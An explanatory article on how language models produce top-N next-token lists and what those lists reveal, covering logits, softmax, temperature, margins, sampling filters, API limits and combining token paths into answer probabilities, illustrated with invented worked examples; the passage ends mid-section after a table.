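# Top-N next-token distributions and the alternative answers they show

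## How a language model produces a ranked list of next tokens

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Chat systems such as ChatGPT are built around one. The text grows by one unit, called a token, at a time. At each step, the model takes in all the text so far and gives every token in a fixed vocabulary a probability of coming next. A much simpler routine then picks one token and adds it to the text. The probabilities of all the tokens at one step make up the next-token distribution. A top-N list shows the N most probable tokens in order, with their probabilities. Papers also use the term top-k.

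Most users see only the token that the decoding routine picked. The rest of the list interests people because it might show that the displayed answer was only slightly more probable than another, or that the correct answer ranked second. But it might show neither. A top-five list always contains five tokens, so some may be included only to fill the list, even if their probabilities are very low.

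### Tokens and logits

A token is often a whole word, but it can also be part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, puts the typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens and estimates that 30 to 40% of them are fragments of words. The usual algorithm, byte-pair encoding, builds the vocabulary based on how often chunks of text occur, so common words tend to get their own token and rare names tend to be split into several. The top entry in a list may therefore be only the first syllable of an answer. Models also differ in how they split the same word.

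To rank the tokens, the model needs a score for each one. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, lay out the arithmetic. The model first boils the text so far down to a single vector $h$, which is just a row of numbers. It also holds a stored vector $w_i$ and a stored number $b_i$ for each token $i$ in the vocabulary. The score is

$$z_i = w_i \cdot h + b_i$$

where the dot means: multiply the two vectors number by number and add up the results. The sum comes out large when $w_i$ and $h$ line up. This raw score is the token's logit, and it can be any number, positive or negative. The stored vectors stay fixed once training ends, while $h$ changes with every token of text, which is why the same word can score high after one sentence and low after another.

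Training sets the model's weights. The model predicts the next token of an existing text trillions of times, and each time the training procedure adjusts the weights so that the actual next token would have scored a little higher. A logit therefore reflects what tends to come next in text, and only indirectly what is true. Every token gets a logit, so even the tokens for "carburettor" have logits after "The capital of Washington state is".

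### From logits to probabilities

In this invented example, someone asks a model for the capital of Washington state. The answer is Olympia, but Seattle is the largest city and an easy wrong guess. The model has a vocabulary of only six tokens and gives them the logits in the second column.

| Token | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability, T = 1 | Log probability, T = 1 | Probability, T = 0.5 | Probability, T = 2 |
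|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 3.0 | 20.09 | 0.405 | −0.905 | 0.528 | 0.303 |
| Olympia | 2.8 | 16.44 | 0.331 | −1.105 | 0.354 | 0.274 |
| The | 2.2 | 9.03 | 0.182 | −1.705 | 0.107 | 0.203 |
| Tacoma | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.055 | −2.905 | 0.010 | 0.111 |
| Spokane | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.020 | −3.905 | 0.001 | 0.068 |
| unsure | −1.0 | 0.37 | 0.007 | −4.905 | 0.0002 | 0.041 |

Logits do not add up to anything in particular, so they cannot serve as probabilities. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one:

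$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

With $T = 1$, each token's probability is $e$ (about 2.718) raised to the power of its logit, divided by the sum of these powers. The sum here is 49.64, so "Seattle" gets 20.09 / 49.64, or about 0.405, and "Olympia" gets 0.331. The top-3 list for this step is "Seattle", "Olympia", "The".

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to all six logits leaves every probability unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, which cancels. A token's probability also depends on the logits of the other tokens. Removing "The" from the vocabulary would raise the probability of "Olympia" from 0.331 to 0.405, even though the logit for "Olympia" stays the same.

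The $T$ in the formula is the temperature, which the user or the software sets. *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* (2026) credits it to a 1985 paper by Ackley and colleagues. A low temperature widens the differences between logits and a high one narrows them. At $T = 0.5$, the probability of Seattle rises to 0.528 and that of "The" falls to 0.107, while at $T = 2$ the probabilities of the six tokens are much closer together. The ranking is the same in all three columns because dividing every logit by the same positive number cannot change their order. Olympia's probability rises slightly between $T = 1$ and $T = 0.5$, even though it ranks second, because the tokens below it lose more than Seattle gains. At still lower temperatures, it falls toward zero. A probability is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the temperature.

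Most software reports the natural logarithm of a token's probability, called the log probability or logprob, instead of the probability itself. The logprob is zero for a token with probability 1 and negative for any other token, and each drop of 0.69 halves the probability. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a worked guide for programmers, points out that logprobs are useful because they can be added where probabilities would have to be multiplied.

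### One token at a time

That matters because an answer usually runs to more than one token. Once the routine has picked a token, it joins the text, the model computes a new vector $h$, and the whole vocabulary gets new logits. If the first token is "The", the second list ranks what might follow "The", and the first list has no further bearing on it. The probability of a longer text is the product of the probabilities at each step, as Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, write it:

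$$p(\text{text}) = \prod_t p(\text{token}_t \mid \text{everything before it})$$

Suppose the model in the example gives "capital" a probability of 0.9 after "The". Then "The capital" has probability 0.182 × 0.9, or about 0.164. Log probabilities are added instead of multiplied, so the same calculation is −1.705 − 0.105 = −1.810.

Hydari and Iqbal count about $9.5 \times 10^{93}$ possible sequences of only 20 tokens when there are 50,000 tokens to choose from at each step. No list could rank them all, so a top-N list ranks single next tokens at one point in one text. Turning those tokens into answers takes further work.

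Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time, and the resulting answer is the model's preferred answer. An alternative is any other answer that a reader can get from a top-N list or from continuing the tokens on it. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so at temperature 1 the invented model would open its reply with "Olympia" about one time in three and with "Seattle" about two times in five. Users who want greedy decoding often set the temperature to 0. The formula would then divide by zero, but Hydari and Iqbal note that software usually treats 0 as an instruction to take the top token.

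### Margin and entropy

The margin is the log probability of the first-ranked token minus that of the second. In the example it is −0.905 − (−1.105) = 0.2. The total in the softmax cancels, so the margin is also just the difference between the two logits, divided by the temperature:

$$\ln p_1 - \ln p_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{T}$$

The margin between two tokens is the difference between their log probabilities. If Seattle has a margin of 0.2 over Olympia at temperature 1, it is $e^{0.2}$, or about 1.22, times as probable. The margin is divided by the temperature, so at temperature 0.5 it is 0.4. Removing "The" from the vocabulary would change both probabilities but not their ratio, so the margin is more stable than either probability. The same measure works for whole answers. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of compressed models that choose between fixed options, takes the log probability of the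 top option minus that of the best other one.

When the top two logits are close, rounding can change which token ranks first. Du and Khan (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran the same models on the same prompts and hardware in BF16 and FP16, two formats that store each number in 16 bits, always taking the top token. Across six models and three benchmarks, between 49 and 100% of the prompts gave different text in the two formats. Whether the top token changed at a given step depended mainly on how large the margin between the top two logits was compared with how much rounding had changed it. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports a similar result for one 7-billion-parameter model on a set of mathematics problems. Over 90% of the answers diverged at some point between configurations in BF16, compared with 2.2%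 with 32-bit numbers.

Most steps are not near ties. *MarginGate* (2026) found that flips at individual tokens were rare, and that rechecking the 18.56% of steps with a small margin was enough to get identical text every time on the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B. But a long answer has many steps, and one flip can change the rest of the text.

Real lists also contain exact ties. OpenAI asked a model to complete "My least favorite TV show" and got "is" and "My" with the same log probability, −0.70817715, or 49.25% each. Every gap between neighbouring log probabilities in the guide's lists is a multiple of an eighth, which suggests that the logits were rounded, so the two tokens may not have been exactly tied before rounding. The tie is between continuing the user's sentence with "is" and starting it again with "My", so it has nothing to do with television.

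Entropy measures how spread out the whole distribution is:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability and, with six tokens, at most $\ln 6$, about 1.79, when they share it equally. The example's entropy is 1.32 at temperature 1 and 1.00 at temperature 0.5. Entropy includes the tokens that the margin ignores, but it does not depend on which token has which probability. *Interpreting Deep Classifier by Visual Distillation of Dark Knowledge* (2018) describes this limitation for image classifiers. A classifier that splits its probability between cat and dog has the same entropy as one that splits it in the same proportions between cat and airplane, although the second confusion is more concerning.

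### Why the second answer is informative

Two variants of the invented model give the same answer as the original but have different distributions. In the first, Seattle's logit is 6.0 instead of 3.0, which gives Seattle a probability of 0.93, Olympia 0.04, and a margin of 3.2. In the second, Olympia and Spokane swap logits, so Spokane comes second with 0.331 and Olympia fifth with 0.020. All three models answer "Seattle" under greedy decoding, so a test that marks only the printed answer gives each of them zero. Yet the original is close to giving the right answer, Olympia, while the first variant is nowhere near it and the second is just as close to a different wrong answer, Spokane. The margin distinguishes the first variant from the original, but the swap in the second leaves both the margin and the entropy unchanged, so somebody has to read the names on the list to see the difference.

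Compressing a model, which means storing its numbers more coarsely to make it cheaper to run, can change its answers without changing its accuracy. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original. Accuracy was identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those 145 some answers had changed from right to wrong and equally many from wrong to right. In the most extreme case, 17.17% of the answers changed in each direction, though this was a small test of 198 questions from the noisier part of the data. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) had already described such flips and proposed also comparing the two models' full output distributions. The difference between the distributions correlated well with the share of flipped answers. Comparing distributions can also reveal a change before any answer flips,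 which is why *Sirius-Tiamat* measures the shift in probabilities separately.

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) points out that the probabilities an image classifier gives to wrong classes carry information. Even when all these probabilities are tiny, some are far larger than others. For example, a network that classifies a photograph of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a very low probability, yet "carrot" gets a far lower one. With handwritten digits, the network might give one particular 2 a one in a million chance of being a 3 and a one in a billion chance of being a 7, and reverse the two figures for a 2 in different handwriting. These ratios show which 2s look like 3s and which look like 7s, information that the label "2" doesn't contain.

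In distillation, a small network learns to reproduce a large network's probabilities, usually at a raised temperature so that the small probabilities count for more. "Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" tested this on a standard set of handwritten digits. The large network made 67 errors, and a small one with ordinary training made 146. When the small network also had to match the large one's probabilities at temperature 20, it made 74. In a second test, every 3 was removed from the images that the small network learned from. It then got 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set wrong, mostly because its bias for the class "3" was far too low. Raising that bias by 3.5 reduced the errors on threes to 14, though the 3.5 was chosen using the test results, which makes the figure look slightly better than it should. The small network had never seen a 3, so it could only have learned what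 one looks like from the probability of "3" that the large network gave to pictures of other digits.

Not everyone accepts that this is why distillation works so well in general. *Born-Again Neural Networks* (Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the large network's probabilities help mainly by giving more weight to the examples it classifies with high confidence. One experiment kept only the top probability, as a weight on each example, and the other shuffled the remaining probabilities among the wrong classes, so that the garbage truck's share might go to the carrot. The paper reported effects from both the predicted and the non-predicted classes. *What Do Students Learn?* (2026) cites work that attributes most of the benefit to regularisation, meaning that softer targets keep the small network from fitting its training labels too tightly. Some of the gain in accuracy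 may well come from regularisation, but neither explanation accounts for the missing 3s, because reweighting 2s and 7s could not teach a network the shape of a digit that never appears as a label.

Hinton and colleagues also warned that the very negative logits could be mostly noise because training hardly constrains them, though they might also carry useful knowledge. This warning applies directly to top-N lists. Hinton and colleagues thought experiments had to determine which effect dominates. When they shrank the small network to 30 units per layer, moderate temperatures of 2.5 to 4 worked best, which they took as a strong hint that ignoring the most negative logits can help.

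Even a short top-N list can reach deep into the tail of the distribution, because when one token has nearly all the probability, the second token is already very unlikely. OpenAI had a model sort news headlines into Technology, Politics, Sports and Art. For a story about a mayor and public transport, "Politics" had practically all the probability, and the runner-up was the fragment "Polit", with a log probability of −16.0, or about one chance in nine million. For a story about a tennis champion who performs with a symphony orchestra, "Art" had 97.23% and the runner-up was "Sports" with 1.39%.

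"Sports" looks like a second reading of the headline, and "Polit" looks like a leftover. Both hold the same rank in their lists, and the guide calls both kinds of entry alternatives that the model "considered", a word that can mean several things. The probabilities help to tell these two apart, but a token with 1.39% could also be a leftover, and in the digit experiment a probability of one in a million could carry information. So neither rank nor probability settles whether a token on the list is an answer that the model has some basis for.

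## How top-N lists are obtained and what they leave out

Someone who runs a model on their own machine can read the whole next-token distribution, but a company's servers may return probabilities for only 20 tokens, for one token, or for none. The software may also have changed the probabilities before reporting them.

### Running the model locally

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough hardware can run the model on a text and get the logit of every token in the vocabulary. They can then choose any N, apply any temperature, and look up the token ranked 40,000th as easily as the one ranked second.

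Most people get these numbers from an inference server, a program that loads a model and answers requests. One open-source server, vLLM, returns at most 20 log probabilities per position by default, a limit its developers copied from OpenAI's service. Setting the limit to −1 removes it, but the machine may then run out of memory, according to the documentation. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, returning every log probability for a 1,000-token answer would mean returning 150 million of them.

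### Values before and after filtering

Between computing the logits and picking a token, the software usually adjusts the distribution. It applies the temperature, and it may also lower the logits of tokens that have already appeared or ban some tokens. It may then apply a top-k or top-p filter. A top-k filter keeps only the k most probable tokens, though confusingly, papers also use "top-k" for the list itself. A top-p filter keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Google Cloud's *Generate content with the Gemini API* gives the example of three tokens with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With top-p at 0.5, the filter removes the third token.

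A top-N list can show the distribution before or after temperature, penalties and filters change it. By default, vLLM reports the log probabilities from before these steps ("raw_logprobs"). The "processed_logprobs" mode reports them from after, and two other modes do the same for logits. vLLM's guide lists this default as a change from the previous version of the engine, so a script written for the old version may now return different numbers for the same request.

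This table shows the difference for the invented model from the previous section, which has to name the capital of Washington state. The last column shows the result of applying a temperature of 0.5 and then a top-p filter of 0.8.

| Token | Raw | After temperature 0.5 | After temperature 0.5 and top-p 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.405 | 0.528 | 0.599 |
| Olympia | 0.331 | 0.354 | 0.401 |
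| The | 0.182 | 0.107 | 0 |
| Tacoma | 0.055 | 0.010 | 0 |
| Spokane | 0.020 | 0.001 | 0 |
| unsure | 0.007 | 0.0002 | 0 |

After the temperature step, Seattle and Olympia together have 0.882, which exceeds 0.8, so the filter removes everything else and the software rescales their probabilities to sum to one. Someone who sees only the last column might conclude that the model had only two answers. The first column alone might also mislead a reader, who would expect Seattle in 40% of samples when it actually appears in 60%.

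The raw values are usually better for studying alternatives, because the filters are part of the decoding routine and a user can change them without changing the model. The processed values are better for predicting what the software will print. A study should report which it used, since a margin of 0.2 in the raw list can become 0.4 in the processed one.

### What hosted services return

In December 2023, OpenAI returned up to five alternatives per position. The limit later rose to 20, the figure given in *topLogprobs property*, a pub.dev page for a third-party library that works with OpenAI's service. Providers cap the list partly because outsiders can work out some of a model's internal structure from enough complete distributions.

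OpenAI's newest models return a top-N list only when reasoning is off, and some never return one. As of 22 October 2026, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells programmers to remove the request for top log probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none", which makes the model answer without first writing a reasoning trace. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer this setting. GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model in the family, and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so neither returns a list. The guide also tells programmers to remove the temperature and top-p settings whenever reasoning is on.

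Even with reasoning off, a request may fail. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user tested several earlier models with different settings. GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives, the most the user requested. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 returned one, but gave a server error when the user requested two or more. Another participant later got 20 from GPT-5.4, but the same request to GPT-5.4-mini still failed. These look like faults in the service, because nothing in the error messages indicated that the models lacked the feature. They would still have stopped any experiment that needed the second-ranked token.

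Google began offering top-N lists for its Gemini models in 2025 but has apparently withdrawn them from newer models. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, announced log probabilities for the Gemini models in July 2025 and claimed that the model's reasoning was "no longer a black box", which seems too strong a claim for a list of next tokens. Users then reported, in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, that requests to two preview models had suddenly begun to fail with a message that the model did not support log probabilities. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, got them from Gemini 2.5 Flash but not from 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash. Someone replied that this was intended and that the 3.X models no longer return them, but the reply does not show whether its writer works for Google.

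Yet on 30 October 2026, Google Cloud still listed the setting with a range of 1 to 20 and no exceptions. A user reported in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* that they found no such setting in the Interactions API, a newer way of calling Gemini. Sending a test request is therefore a safer check than reading the documentation.

Research on top-N lists can only cover models that return them. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, left out Gemini and Anthropic's Claude because they could not get token log probabilities from them. They tested four OpenAI models with reasoning off and three models with public weights: Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 9B. They warn that this is not a representative sample of frontier models, and much of the other research on top-N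 lists has the same limitation.

### How probable an unlisted token can be

A token that is missing from a list can still have a substantial probability, but the list limits how large it can be. Call the listed probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots, p_N$, in descending order. An unlisted token ranks below the last listed one, so its probability can't exceed $p_N$. All the probabilities sum to one, so it also can't exceed what the listed tokens leave over. Therefore

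$$p_{\text{unlisted}} \le \min\left(p_N,\ 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i\right)$$

With N = 3, the example's list contains Seattle, Olympia and "The", which have a total probability of 0.918. An unlisted token can't be more probable than "The", which has 0.182, or exceed the remaining 0.082, so its probability is at most 0.082. Its log probability is at most ln 0.082, or about −2.50, which makes Seattle's margin over it at least 1.59. Tacoma, the most probable unlisted token, actually has 0.055, and Seattle's margin over it is 2.0.

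At temperature 2 the distribution is flatter. The three listed tokens leave a total probability of 0.220 for all the others, but the last of the three has only 0.203, so no unlisted token can have more than 0.203. Tacoma has 0.111.

The limit $p_N$ applies to each unlisted token separately. Several unlisted tokens can express the same answer, for instance with and without a capital letter, and their combined probability can exceed $p_N$, up to the whole remainder. If the 20th token on a list has a probability of 0.001 and the list leaves out 0.05, no missing token can have more than 0.001, but 50 missing tokens that all begin the same answer could total 0.05.

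Some services add an extra entry that can cause errors in the calculation. Oracle's *Namespace Logprobs* explains that its service also returns the log probability of the sampled token, so a request for five tokens may return six. If the example's routine samples Spokane, a request for three tokens returns Seattle, Olympia, "The" and Spokane. Taking Spokane's 0.020 as $p_N$ would wrongly suggest that Tacoma has at most 0.020. The correct $p_N$ is still the third-ranked token's 0.182. Spokane's probability can, however, be subtracted from the remainder, which falls from 0.082 to 0.062.

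The bound holds only for the distribution that the software reports. In the last column of the table above, the probabilities of Seattle and Olympia add up to one, so the bound for every other token is zero. The software can't print any other token at those settings, but the model assigned Tacoma a probability of 0.055 before the filter removed it.

### Why rescaling inflates the listed tokens

The probabilities on a list usually add up to less than one. Dividing each by their total makes them look like a complete distribution, but it gives the missing tokens' probability to the listed ones. In the example, the total is 0.918, so every entry rises by about 9%: Seattle from 0.405 to 0.441, Olympia from 0.331 to 0.361 and "The" from 0.182 to 0.198.

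Rescaling preserves the ratios between the entries, and so the margins. The rescaled figures correctly give each token's probability if the next token is one of these three, but comparing them across lists can mislead. If another list's top token has a probability of 0.15 and that list adds up to 0.30, rescaling raises the token to 0.50, above Seattle at 0.441, even though Seattle was more than twice as probable before rescaling.

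Rescaling also distorts the entropy. The example's true entropy is 1.32, but the three rescaled probabilities give 1.05. With a realistic vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the same three original probabilities would be consistent with an entropy anywhere from 1.25, if one token held the missing 0.082, to 2.20, if the other 99,997 tokens shared it evenly. A tail too improbable to affect the preferred answer can therefore change the entropy a great deal. Leaving the probabilities as they are and adding a row for everything unlisted is safer.

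### Coverage

The sum of a list's probabilities can also overstate how much the list shows about the answers, because some entries may not be answers. Coverage counts only the valid ones. In the example, Seattle and Olympia are cities and "The" isn't, so the top-3 list has a coverage of 0.736 although its entries sum to 0.918. Extending the list to all six tokens adds Tacoma and Spokane and raises the coverage to 0.811. It can't go higher, because "The" could lead to any of the cities and only the next position would show which. A prompt that asks for only the city's name might solve that problem.

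Montero-Porras and colleagues had models play two games in which each player picks a whole number from 0 to 30. In one, the number is how much to take from a shared resource, and in the other it is how much to pay into a common fund. Some prompts came with a number already filled in, and the researchers measured how much probability this default added to its own number. They needed the probabilities of many different numbers but had requested only five tokens per position, so they built their analysis around how much those five tokens covered.

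They added up the probabilities of the valid answers in the top five and flagged every case in which the total was below 0.90. They excluded these cases from any analysis that needed the whole distribution, and never estimated the missing values. With a coverage of 0.90, the unlisted tokens share at most 0.10, which limits the error in any one number. Most of the effects they found were much larger. In the resource game, the average increase in the default's probability ranged from 0.415 to 0.703, depending on the wording of the prompt.

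The rule makes each remaining measurement more trustworthy, but it also affects which ones remain. The researchers point out that a model that puts nearly all its probability on one number passes easily, while a model that spreads it over many numbers may fail. If a model gave all 31 numbers the same probability and each were a single token, the top five would cover only 16%. The rule is therefore most likely to exclude the cases with the most alternatives, which are often the ones that interest readers of top-N lists. The paper's table for two of the defaults has three empty cells out of 56, but the paper doesn't separate low coverage from failed requests as causes, so it's unclear how many the rule removed. The researchers also dropped an eighth model, Qwen3-235B, which the paper attributes to low baseline coverage in one place and to technical limits at the provider in another.

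A coverage cutoff of 0.90 suits a study of large shifts in probability, but someone looking for an answer with a probability of 0.02 would need much higher coverage to rule it out.

### Why the same request can give different lists

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of addition. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1.004 at each step and rounds it to 1.00, so the total is 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, then 1.008, which rounds to 1.01.

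A logit is the result of many such sums. Servers usually process several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change how the chip divides up the additions. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab identified changes in batch size as the main reason hosted models give different answers to the same prompt at temperature 0. The logits for one person's question can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at the time.

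The size of the effect depends on the number format. BF16, the 16-bit format from the previous section, keeps only eight significant binary digits, so a logit between 16 and 32 has to be a multiple of an eighth. A tiny difference in a sum can push such a logit to the next multiple, which makes the token about 13% more or less probable relative to the others. Two tokens whose exact logits differ by 0.05 may end up tied or 0.125 apart, so the gap in the list is partly due to rounding, and the two may change places in another run. This helps explain why answers diverged far more often in BF16 than with 32-bit numbers in the study of numerical nondeterminism from the previous section.

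Switching software can have a similar effect. In *Numerical Difference between vLLM logprobs and huggingface logprobs*, a user compared vLLM's log probabilities with those from the Hugging Face library and found relative differences of less than 1% with 32-bit numbers. For log probabilities near −1, a 1% error is 0.01, so in the worst case two tokens less than 0.02 apart could swap ranks. Seattle's margin of 0.2 over Olympia is ten times that, so their order would not change.

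Fixing the settings does not fully remove the variation on hosted services. Google Cloud describes Gemini's responses at temperature 0 as "mostly deterministic". Google Cloud's *GenerationConfig* adds that a fixed seed, the number that starts the random number generator, doesn't guarantee the same output. Sending the same request several times shows how much the log probabilities vary. If the gap between two tokens' log probabilities is smaller than that variation, their order on any one list means little, and it is better to treat them as tied.

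### Repeated sampling as a substitute

When a service returns no list, a user can ask the same question many times and count the answers. At temperature 1 and without filters, the share of each answer approaches its probability as the number of samples grows. The method works with every chat system and counts whole answers instead of first tokens.

Its weakness is rare answers. If an answer has probability $p$, one sample misses it with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent samples all miss it with probability

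$$(1-p)^n$$

The chance that an answer with a probability of 0.01 never appears in 100 samples is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. Getting that chance below 5% takes 299 samples, or 2,995 for an answer with a probability of 0.001. A top-20 list might show the same answer after a single request if the answer's first token is among the 20 most likely.

Sampling also makes it hard to rank answers with similar probabilities. In 100 samples from the example, Seattle should appear about 40 times and Olympia about 33, but there is roughly a 20% chance that Olympia appears at least as often. It takes around 370 samples to bring that chance below 5%. Montero-Porras and colleagues cited this kind of noise as a reason to use log probabilities.

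If a filter removes an answer, that answer will never appear, however many samples someone draws. A participant in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* claimed that OpenAI at one time fixed top-p at 0.98 for its GPT-5 models, whatever value the user requested. If that is right, a model like the one in the example could never have replied "unsure", because the five more probable tokens add up to 0.993 and the filter would have cut off the sixth.

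The samples also have to be independent. Reusing one seed may produce the same answer repeatedly, which looks like certainty. Gemini picks a random seed by default. It can also return several responses to one request, a feature that is in preview. Google Cloud charges for the input only once per request, which makes repeated sampling cheaper, but each sample still adds to the output cost.

Still, for GPT-6 Astra and other models that always reason before answering, sampling may be the best option. Each sample includes a new reasoning trace, so the counts reflect variation in the reasoning as well as in the final choice of words.

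### Lists that the model writes itself

A user can also ask any chat system for its five most likely answers, with a probability for each. The system will produce a list that looks much like a top-N list.

But the model produces this list the same way as any other text, one token at a time. Suppose that the invented model writes "Olympia, 85%; Seattle, 10%; Tacoma, 5%". At the first percentage, it computes a new distribution over tokens such as "85", "90" and "70", some of them nearly tied, and the decoding routine picks one. It doesn't look up the 0.331 that it gave to "Olympia" when the original question stood alone. The request for five answers has also changed the text, and with it the vector $h$ and all the logits, so even the order of the answers may differ.

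The two kinds of list can disagree without either containing an error, because the list of tokens shows how the model would continue one particular text, while the written list is the model's reply to a different question. The written list may be more useful for some purposes because it gives whole answers, can include an answer that 100 samples would miss, and might put the correct one first where the original question would have led to "Seattle". Finding out whether the percentages are accurate requires checking them against the facts.

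If a service returns log probabilities, a user can compare them with the percentages the model writes for the same question. Without them, the user can't tell how far the written percentages differ from the model's distribution, so the percentages can't substitute for it.

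## From tokens to answers

When asked for the capital of Washington state, the invented model ranks "Seattle" above "Olympia", but only as first tokens. Ranking the answers requires following each first token, including "The", to the end of the reply, which can change which answer comes first.

### Why the two rankings differ

One answer can take up several places on the list. A vocabulary may have separate tokens for "Olympia", "olympia" and " Olympia" with a space in front, and each takes part of the answer's probability. In OpenAI's headline example, the runner-up to "Politics" was the fragment "Polit", which probably continues with "ics", so it may not be a different answer.

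One token can also begin several answers. "New" starts New York, New Delhi and New Zealand, so its probability is the total for everything that starts with "New".

Almost any answer can follow an opener such as "The" or "Sure". *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) measured how much the first token matters by starting the answer with each of the 20 most probable first tokens in turn and letting the model continue from there, a method called forced continuation. The base version of Gemma 4 31B, which has been trained only to predict text, answered correctly 70.01% of the time after its top token and 55.30% after the 20th. The post-trained version, which was trained further to follow instructions, put nearly all its probability on one first token, yet it was about equally accurate after any of the 20.

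### Adding up the paths

An answer's probability is the total probability of all the texts that express it. It takes four steps to work it out from top-N lists:

1. Write each listed token into the text and request the next list. Repeat this with the tokens on the new lists until each text ends.
2. Multiply the probabilities along each path.
3. Decide which answer each finished text gives. "Olympia" and "The capital is Olympia." both count as Olympia.
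4. Add up the probabilities of all the paths that lead to the same answer.

Wagner and Abend write the third step as a function $\phi$ that assigns every text $w$ to an answer or marks it as invalid. The probability of answer $a$ to question $x$ is then

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{w:\,\phi(w)=a}\ \prod_t p(w_t \mid x, w_{<t})$$

where $w_{<t}$ is the part of the text before token $t$. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) gives the same sum in logarithms, but anyone who works that way has to turn each path's log probability back into a probability before adding up different paths.

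Suppose that in the example, "The" leads to Olympia 80% of the time and to Seattle 20% of the time. Then

$$P(\text{Olympia}) = 0.331 + 0.182 \times 0.8 = 0.477$$
$$P(\text{Seattle}) = 0.405 + 0.182 \times 0.2 = 0.441$$

Seattle led by 0.2 as a token, but Olympia leads by about 0.08 as an answer. The order reverses whenever "The" leads to Olympia more than about 70% of the time and to Seattle otherwise. Greedy decoding still prints "Seattle", the less probable answer, because it chooses the first token without accounting for what follows "The".

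Temperature can change the ranking of the answers even though it doesn't change the ranking of the tokens. At a temperature of 0.5, "The" has a probability of 0.107. Even if "The" always led to Olympia, that answer would total 0.461, which is less than the 0.528 for "Seattle" alone.

Following every path takes a lot of computation, since 20 tokens at each step give 3.2 million paths of five tokens. But many paths don't matter, because a path can't add more to an answer's probability than the probability it has so far. If "The" had a probability of only 0.05, it couldn't make up the 0.073 difference between Seattle and Olympia, so there would be no need to expand it. The same reasoning applies to tokens missing from the list, using the limit on their probability described in the previous section.

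*One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (2026) estimates an answer's probability by the probability of its first token, provided the model would continue from that token to the full answer. If two answers share a first token, it combines them into one score. The paper notes that the first token's probability is an upper bound on that of the complete answer. This is true of one particular text, but the total for an answer with several wordings can exceed the bound. For example, Olympia's total is 0.477, while the token "Olympia" has a probability of 0.331.

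### Where an answer ends

Numbers need an extra rule because some tokenisers split them into digits, so that "23" becomes "2" and then "3". In their study of default numbers, Montero-Porras and colleagues calculated the probability of each two-digit number by multiplying the probability of its first digit by that of its second digit given the first. They counted a single digit as an answer only if the next token was the end-of-text token.

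Suppose that the first token is "2" with a probability of 0.50, and that the next is "0" with a probability of 0.6, "3" with 0.3 or the end of the text with 0.1. The answer 20 then has a probability of 0.30, 23 has 0.15 and 2 has 0.05. Without the rule, "2" would get the whole 0.50 and look like the most likely answer. Models split numbers into tokens differently, so the researchers worked out from each response whether the model had written the number in one token or two.

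Words can cause the same problem. *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) had models label claims as SUPPORTS or REFUTES. The tokeniser split the first label into "S", "UPPORT" and "S" and the second into "REF" and "UTES". The study added up the log probabilities of all the tokens in each label and checked that the word ended there. In rare cases, the most probable first token belonged to one label, but the other label was more probable as a whole. For example, if "S" has a probability of 0.5 and continues to SUPPORTS 60% of the time, while "REF" has a probability of 0.4 and continues to REFUTES 95% of the time, the total is 0.30 for SUPPORTS and 0.38 for REFUTES.

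### How filters favour short tokens

As long as the software samples from the full distribution at temperature 1, splitting an answer into several tokens doesn't change its probability, because the product of the token probabilities along its path is the same. But filters and low temperatures act on one token at a time, and they favour tokens, often short ones, that begin many answers.

Suppose someone asks another invented model to name any city in Washington state. "Seattle", "Olympia" and "Tacoma" are single tokens, but the tokeniser splits "Kennewick" and "Kent" after "Ken". The model gives the five answers the probabilities in the second column.

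| Answer | Full distribution | Top-k filter, k = 2 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.25 | 0.455 | 0.246 |
| Olympia | 0.23 | 0 | 0.208 |
| Tacoma | 0.22 | 0 | 0.191 |
| Kennewick | 0.16 | 0.291 | 0.201 |
| Kent | 0.14 | 0.255 | 0.154 |

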